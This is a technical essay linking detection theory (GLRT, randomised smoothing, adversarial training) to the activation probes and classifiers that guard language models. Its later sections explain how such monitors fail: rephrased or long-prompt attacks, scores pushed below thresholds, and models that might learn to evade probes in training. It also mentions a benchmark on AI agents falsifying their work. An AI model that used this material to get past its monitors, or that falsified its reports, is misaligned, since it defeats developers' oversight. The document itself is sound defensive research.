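The minimax filter treats every input as if it had suffered the worst attack. In *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021) propose a detector that instead estimates the attack from the input. For each class, it finds the allowed disturbance that best explains the difference between the input and the class mean, then chooses the class with the smallest remaining difference. This is an example of a generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT).

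Under an ℓ∞ limit, the detector can do this one coordinate at a time. Define

g(t) = sign(t) · max(|t| − ε, 0)

The detector computes the difference between the input x and the mean μₖ of each class k, applies g to every coordinate, and picks the class with the smallest

Cₖ = ‖g(x − μₖ)‖²

A difference of up to ε between an input and a mean adds no penalty, because the attacker could have caused all of it. Suppose that a coordinate has means of +1 and −1 and that ε = 0.5. An input of 0.7 is 0.3 from the positive mean, which gives a penalty of 0, and 1.7 from the negative mean, which gives a penalty of (1.7 − 0.5)² = 1.44.

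The minimax filter applies the same function g to the template, so it discards faint coordinates regardless of the data. The GLRT applies g to the data and can still use those coordinates if the attack is weak. The table gives error rates for two problems that Puranik and colleagues use, both with ε = 1. The GLRT figures are approximate.

| Coordinates of μ | Actual changes | Ordinary filter | Minimax filter | GLRT |
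|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 1.1, eighteen of 0.9 (σ = 1) | none | 0.002% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Same | 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 4% |
| Same | 1 | 63% | 44% | 60% |
| One of 2, nine of 0.5 (σ = 0.5) | 1 | 58% | 2.3% | 9% |

In the first problem, eighteen of the twenty coordinates are slightly too faint for the minimax filter to use, which greatly raises its error rate when the attack is weak. Ignoring them gains little at full attack strength, where no detector can get its error rate below 44%. The second problem has one strong coordinate and nine faint ones. Under a full attack, the GLRT makes far fewer errors than the ordinary filter but still about four times as many as the minimax filter, because the faint coordinates add noise that favours the wrong class.

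Puranik and colleagues prove that this disadvantage disappears as the noise gets weaker. With almost no noise, the GLRT makes almost no errors as long as at least one coordinate of μ exceeds ε. The ordinary filter does so only if ε is below ‖μ‖²/‖μ‖₁. In the example with one coordinate of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, the ordinary filter would fail above ε = 0.18, while the GLRT would work almost up to 1.

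The GLRT also extends easily to more than two classes, a case where nobody has found the minimax detector under an ℓ∞ limit. But it requires knowing the mean of each class and the noise distribution, and both are unknown for photographs.

### A guarantee from added noise

Randomised smoothing adds noise whose distribution the defender knows exactly, so the defender doesn't need a model of the data. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds white Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common answer.

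Suppose the base classifier assigns class A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and the runner-up, class B, to a share p_B. An attacker adds a disturbance δ to x. The defender wants to know how far p_A can fall, whatever the base classifier is.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the worst-case base classifier if "a noisy copy of x" is the signal hypothesis and "a noisy copy of x + δ" is the noise hypothesis. The base classifier's region for A then has a detection rate of p_A, and the worst case is the region with that detection rate and the lowest possible false-alarm rate. By the lemma, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives this region. For two Gaussians with the same white noise, that threshold is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

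A flat boundary that leaves a share p_A of the copies on A's side lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Adding δ moves the input towards it by ‖δ‖, so A's share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

By the same argument, B's share can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A stays ahead as long as the first number is larger than the second, which holds for every disturbance shorter than

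R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is 1.16. No disturbance shorter than 1.16 can change the smoothed classifier's output.

Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error gives the same 1.16 for these numbers. They used it as an estimate, which is accurate only if the boundary is nearly flat. In smoothing, the formula gives a guarantee, because a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack is the worst case. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still have errors much closer to x.

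Cohen and colleagues also prove that R can't be increased without more information about the base classifier. For any disturbance longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B exists for which the disturbance changes the smoothed prediction.

If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its decisions, and R equals the true distance to the boundary. The benefit for a neural network must therefore come from its uneven boundary or its training. Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images, since it would otherwise do badly on them. In the Gaussian model, this training adds σ² to the variance of every coordinate, which reduces the weight on faint features much as adversarial training does.

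Their results for ImageNet show how much accuracy the noise costs:

| Noise σ | Correct without attack | Certified radius | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

Later methods have raised these figures. In 2022, Carlini and others certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

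The defender also has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the largest radius they can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. Giving an answer without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds, using 100 copies. The system abstains when the vote is too close, so an attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to make it abstain.

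### Smoothing in high dimensions

The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit. Changing each of n coordinates by ε gives a disturbance of length ε√n, so a certified radius of R only covers changes of up to R/√n per coordinate. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to about 5/255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than 1/255. Covering the usual ImageNet test limit of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6, twice the largest in the table.

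Other kinds of noise don't solve this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that if the noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from the same distribution, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for given class shares and noise strength. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. It mentions a method that extracts more information from the base classifier but is 100 times slower.

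R doesn't depend on n when the perturbation is measured by its ordinary length. Whether a fixed R is useful for larger images depends on whether the signal grows with the number of pixels, a point that Tanay and Griffin dispute with Shi and Ding. Cohen and colleagues argue that the signal does grow, because a larger picture stays recognisable under stronger noise, so the defender can raise σ and certify a larger radius.

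*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that smoothing gets worse as the dimension n grows for ordinary length too, citing an upper bound on R that contains the factor 1/√n. But the bound also contains the typical length of the noise, which is σ√n for Gaussian noise. The factors of √n cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ in any dimension, so the bound shrinks with dimension only if the designer has to keep the noise's total length fixed.

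### Adversarial training and current results

Adversarial training is the most successful method in practice. At each step, the training program searches for the allowed disturbance that raises the loss most on the current images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. This method has the same goal as the minimax filter, but it has no formula for the data and no proof that the search has found the worst disturbance.

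As a result, it is usually impossible to prove exactly how robust such a network is. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, apart from a small sampling error, on the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed disturbance. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on that share, because a better attack might succeed on more images. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and invites researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular network.

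The most common test allows changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on the leaderboard for this test, all published between 2018 and 2024. Accuracy under attack has improved slowly. A 2020 network listed in *Auto-ART* (2026) reached 66%, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* puts the best networks of 2023 at about 71%. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed a very large network by Bartoldson and others in first place, at about 74%.

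Bhagoji and colleagues found a way to test whether such failures are unavoidable. They took 2,000 images from each of two classes and paired as many as they could across the classes, using each image at most once and pairing only images that an attacker could move to the same point. Any classifier must get one image in each pair wrong, so the number of pairs gives a minimum error rate on those images for every classifier.

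For attacks with an ℓ∞ limit, the two classes were so well separated that the minimum error was of little interest. For attacks that limit the length of the disturbance, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the minimum, and the gap grew with the attacker's limit. The gap was largest for CIFAR-10, where training failed completely for disturbances longer than 1.5. Overlap between the classes therefore doesn't explain most of the failures in these tests. However, a larger collection of images would contain more close pairs, so the true minimum could be higher than these estimates.

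### What robustness costs

Adversarially trained networks usually make more errors on ordinary images, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) treats a modest loss of accuracy as a common trade-off. Among the CIFAR-10 networks in *Auto-ART*, one from 2021 is 88.7% accurate without an attack and 66.1% with one, while one from 2023 is 93.7% accurate without an attack and 63.9% with one. An ordinary network reaches about 95% without an attack, so the loss can be small on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* cautions that such comparisons also reflect differences in network design and the amount of training data.

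Detection theory can show when making a classifier robust to attack must make it less accurate without one. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the best robust classifiers for Gaussian classes. With white noise, two equally common classes and a limit on the disturbance's length, the ordinary matched filter is the best detector both with and without an attack, whatever the limit. When one class is more common than the other, no classifier is best in both cases.

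An attack brings the classes closer together, which moves the best threshold toward the rarer class, so the detector misses more of that class. Suppose the classes have means of +2 and −2 with σ = 1, and the positive class makes up 10% of inputs. Without an attack, the best threshold is 0.55. An attacker who can shift inputs by 1 effectively moves the means to +1 and −1, which raises the best threshold to 1.10. If the detector uses this higher threshold when nobody attacks, it misses 18% of positive inputs instead of 7%.

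With three classes, the effect can be more drastic. Dobriban and colleagues describe a case with class means of −μ, 0 and +μ, in which the middle class makes up 30% of inputs. The most robust classifier never chooses the middle class, because an attacker can push that class's inputs across a boundary on either side. A small change in the attacker's limit can make the most robust classifier stop using a class entirely.

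### Why the limit has to come first

Each of these methods starts from a set of disturbances that the designer has chosen. Huber's test needs the share of corrupted observations, the minimax filter and the GLRT need ε, and adversarial training needs a set to search. Smoothing calculates its radius afterwards, but the designer chooses σ beforehand, and because the noise is white, the guarantee always covers disturbances up to a certain length.

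No test can withstand an attacker who can make any change, because the attacker could replace an input with one from the other class, much as a jammer with enough power can imitate any valid transmission. To be useful, the set of allowed changes must include those an attacker might make and exclude those that alter the right answer. Which changes alter the right answer depends on what the classes mean, and the mathematics of detection doesn't determine that. Similarly, the designer of a consistency test for gravitational-wave searches must guess which directions will contain a glitch's energy.

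Protection against one set of disturbances can also increase vulnerability to another. In the example with one coordinate of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, a disturbance that changes all 101 coordinates by 0.1 has length 1.005. If the attacker may use any disturbance of that length, without the limit of 0.1 per coordinate, putting it all into the first coordinate raises the minimax filter's error rate from 3.6% to 50%. The worst disturbance of the same length raises the ordinary filter's error rate to only 21%.

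The robustness of real networks also depends on the kind of disturbance. For ten adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard, *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between different norms. To train against several norms at once, the designer would have to list them, and an attacker could still look for a change outside the list, such as a slight rotation of the image.

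## What this implies for classifiers used as safety measures

AI developers use classifiers to stop people from misusing language models, for instance to get help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Some classifiers read the text that enters and leaves the model. Others, called probes, read the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). Harmful inputs are rare, and some of the people who write them are trying to get past the classifier.

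### Activation probes as matched filters

A linear probe is a linear detector whose input is an activation vector h. To build one, a developer runs the model on texts with and without some property, such as false and true statements, and records the activations. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two groups. The simplest probe uses the difference between them as its weights:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

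This is the matched filter for two classes in white noise, where the "noise" is all the variation within each group. If that variation has covariance Σ, the matched filter for coloured noise has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls both versions a "mass-mean probe", and statisticians know the second as linear discriminant analysis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the two directions are the same if both groups have the same spherical covariance, which is the white-noise condition. The link to matched filters is an inference from the formulas.

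A layer has thousands of dimensions, and with fewer labelled examples than that, the estimated covariance has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

A very large λ gives the difference of means, and a smaller λ corrects more fully for the covariance. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training had an effect similar to raising λ. In theory, a moderate λ also makes a probe harder to fool, because it reduces the weight on faint features.

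### How the variants compare

Researchers usually measure probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. If both groups' scores are Gaussian with equal spread, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so a d′ of 2 gives 0.92.

Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ in three language models, on true and false answers and on positive and negative reviews. The best probes had λ close to the average variance per dimension. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared probes that detect made-up answers on three models and three data sets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to judge whether a model's own answers to trivia questions were correct. The table gives AUROC on data similar to the training data.

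| Study | Difference of means | Covariance-corrected | Best other probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | 0.60–0.89 | 0.96–0.98 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 (regularised logistic regression) |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 0.54–0.66 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.76–0.81 (small neural network) |

The correction helped in every study, and detection theory explains how. The two groups have the same average along any direction perpendicular to the difference of means, so a linear probe can find no signal there. When Lee and colleagues removed the difference of means from the activations, AUROC fell to 0.499. But a probe that also used the other directions did much better than the difference of means alone, so it must have used them to cancel noise, as the heartbeat sensor did in the brain-recording example.

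Estimating the covariance takes a lot of data. Bhandari and colleagues point out that with 20,000 examples of 3,072 numbers each, white noise with a variance of 1 would appear to have variances between 0.37 and 1.94, depending on the direction. Inverting the estimate then gives too much weight to the directions whose variance looks low by chance. This may be why whitening the activations before logistic regression lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790 in Lee and colleagues' tests.

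For one model, the corrected probe of Bhandari and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.59 when trained on 20,000 examples and 0.66 when trained on 1.2 million. If the scores were Gaussian, training on the smaller set reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by about two-thirds. The radar formula of Reed, Mallett and Brennan predicts a reduction of only 15%, but it assumes the template is known. For a signal this faint, errors in the estimated template probably matter more than errors in the estimated covariance.

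### Probes on unfamiliar data

The ranking can reverse when the data change. Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects. In the language model Qwen, the difference of means scored 0.67 on PopQA and the corrected probe only 0.60, although the corrected probe had been far better on familiar questions. We would expect this if the correction had fitted noise specific to the training questions. But in the other two models, the corrected probe remained better. The models also asked for clarification more often on PopQA, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer, so the reversal may have more than one cause.

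Probes can also learn shortcuts. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe for correctness may learn to measure length. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether that word was right. They balanced the examples so that the answer alone did not predict the label. In the language model Gemma, a conventional probe scored 0.77 on familiar questions and 0.54 on PopQA, while the one trained on balanced examples scored 0.76 and 0.65.

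The balanced probe did better in five of six tests on new data sets. The two probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The conventional probe did slightly better on familiar questions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

### Screening whole exchanges

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first large system of this kind, which used one classifier for prompts and another for the model's replies. Anthropic generated artificial training examples using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computation. The system could also miss replies that were recognisably harmful only when read with the prompt.

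Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with one that evaluates the reply in its context, then reduced the computation required in two steps. In the final system, a linear probe monitors every exchange, using activations from all layers of the model. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a small language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

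The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, including their own version of the 2025 design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
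| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system clearly uses much less compute than the old design. The refusal rate fell by less than the original figure of 0.38% suggests, because the newer version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

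The evidence on robustness is weaker because successful attacks were rare. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Attackers' skill and rewards also varied between tests. However, no attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions, despite more than 1,700 hours of effort, which counts in the system's favour.

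### A short attack in a long prompt

Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that these requests are especially hard to detect because they resemble ordinary questions from security professionals. The probes are applied only to the prompt and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Google now uses probes informed by this research in production.

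The main difficulty was prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless computer code.

| Detector | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
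|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe using individual high-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Probe using a sliding window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging a probe's score over every token dilutes a short attack. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 each raise the score by the same amount, the average rises by only 1/9,000 of that amount. The sliding-window probe instead averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, much as a radar receiver slides a template along the signal and takes the strongest match.

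Looking for a peak creates a different problem, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts, and different parts of a prompt behave independently, it will wrongly flag about 59% of 900,000-token prompts. The probe in the second row shows the same pattern. Averaging over a short window reduces these errors because a single odd token can no longer set off an alarm.

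When the sliding-window probe's result was uncertain, which happened for about 8% of prompts, Kramár and colleagues passed the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower average error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

### Rare events and a fixed threshold

Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90% will flag about 90 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, reviewing the false ones takes more than 800 hours.

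If scores for harmful and harmless exchanges are Gaussian with equal spread, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average harmless score. Detecting 90% of harmful exchanges then requires the two averages to be 4.37 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.999. None of the probes in the earlier comparison came close to this. With an AUROC of 0.98, the separation is 2.9 standard deviations, and a classifier with the same false-alarm rate detects only 43% of harmful exchanges.

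Suppose attackers learn to word their requests so that the scores fall by two standard deviations. The average harmful score drops from 4.37 to 2.37, below the threshold of 3.09, and the detection rate falls from 90% to Φ(2.37 − 3.09), or about 24%. The operator might not notice, because the total number of alerts falls by only 66, while the number of false alerts varies by about 100 from one batch of 10 million exchanges to the next.

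| Threshold | False alerts | Harmful exchanges found, no attack | Found when scores fall by two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 10,000 | 90 | 24 |
| 1.60 | 550,000 | nearly 100 | 78 |
| 1.09 | 1.4 million | nearly 100 | 90 |

The middle row has the same flag rate as the probe in Anthropic's final system, which passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage. A threshold this low would be unusable if every alert led to a refusal or a human review. It is practical for a first stage that only selects exchanges for a closer look, and it means an attacker must lower the score much further to escape detection. However, any exchange the first stage misses never reaches the second.

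Real scores may give lower detection rates than Gaussian scores with the same AUROC. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. If its scores were Gaussian, the probe would detect about 79% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 71% at 1%. The actual detection rates were 56.8% and 18.9%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts false alarms for single turns and detections for whole tasks. Still, AUROC was a poor guide to performance at the low false-alarm rates that a safety classifier needs.

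### Lessons for building and testing classifiers

Developers should report selectivity along with accuracy. For a safety classifier, the most informative off-template inputs are harmless ones that resemble the target. The sliding-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of those security questions. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

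A single average can hide a classifier's poor performance on one kind of input. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack, which makes sense when attacks are rare. But by this measure, a probe that missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts still did slightly better than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Separate figures for each kind of input, at the threshold the developer will use, would reveal such a weakness.

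Tests should also include inputs aimed at evading the classifier. The sliding-window probe missed 8.6% of short attacks as originally written and 42% after another language model rephrased them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

The quality of the attack matters as much as its presence, as Saini and colleagues found with neural radio receivers. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for weaknesses in its classifiers, and in 2026 it set out to build an automated system that could find at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, after comparing the two on its biological-weapons classifiers.

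A second check is most useful if it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose that two classifiers each have a separation of d′ and that the noise in their scores has correlation ρ. The average of the two scores then has a separation of

d′√(2 / (1 + ρ))

With d′ = 3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each classifier alone detects 46% of harmful inputs. Averaging their scores raises this to 50% if ρ is 0.9, 65% if ρ is 0.5, and 88% if the noise is independent.

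Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern in attacks collected from human testers. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. They chose the weights for each combination using the same data they tested on, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and text classifier.

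Independence also helps with false alarms. In the example with 10,000 false alerts, a second classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave 100 if its errors were independent of the first's. If it repeated half of the first classifier's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain.

A probe and a text classifier still examine the same exchange. Evidence from outside the exchange, such as an account's history or an AI agent's actions, is more like the second detector site in a gravitational-wave search, because an attacker has to control it separately.

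Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which gives developers a further reason to want monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one motive for the recent work of Anthropic's interpretability team. Some of Anthropic's production monitors translate internal activity into text, but as of this December 2026 update, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

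The watermarking research suggests limiting what a classifier's answers reveal. A numerical score or the exact point at which a classifier cuts off a reply would reveal much more than a refusal does. A developer can withhold such details, limit the number of attempts, and look for accounts that send many requests close to the threshold. The drawback is that honest users learn less about why the system refused their request.

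Keeping a probe's weights secret may not be enough to protect it, because probes for the same property in different models are similar. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between models with a linear map fitted on unrelated text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. Fitting the map requires activations from both models, which outsiders can obtain only if the weights are public.

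### Where the comparison with radar breaks down

A robustness guarantee requires a limit on the size of a change, which is hard to set for text because researchers have no agreed way to measure how small a change is. The number of changed tokens is a poor guide to the change in meaning, since inserting "not" changes one token and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it changes every token. A developer could instead limit the change in the activations and use randomised smoothing to certify a radius within which the classification stays the same. But this would help only if someone could determine which rewordings keep the activations within that radius.

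The √n advantage of an aimed disturbance doesn't apply directly to real attackers, because they choose words and the model determines how those words change the activations. In white noise with 4,000 dimensions, a shift of two standard deviations along a probe's weights is only about 3% as long as a typical noise vector, so an attacker who could edit activations freely could make it easily. The drop in detection rate from 90% to 24% illustrates how sensitive a fixed threshold is to such a shift, but only tests can measure how far real attackers can lower the score.

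The template and the noise are also unknown, so a developer has to infer them from examples. Both can change afterwards, because new kinds of misuse alter the average harmful activation and new customers alter the variation among harmless exchanges. A threshold set on last year's traffic may then give a different false-alarm rate.

If developers trained a model to lower a probe's score, the model's activations would adapt to the probe, whereas an aircraft's echo doesn't adapt to the radar's output. The training gradient with respect to the activations points along the probe's weights, and moving the activations in that direction may lower the score without changing the behaviour much.

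Sadeghi and Becker's steering experiments, which added a vector to the model's activations as it ran, suggest that this concern is realistic. In the experiments on true and false answers, adding the best probe's weights changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as adding the difference of means did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. The probe's weights are a filter, and much of what they contain cancels noise.

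*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that neither Anthropic's nor Google's paper addresses models that learn to evade probes during training. Developers could keep some probes out of training and use them only for measurement. But if probes for the same behaviour rely on similar directions, training against one may weaken the others.
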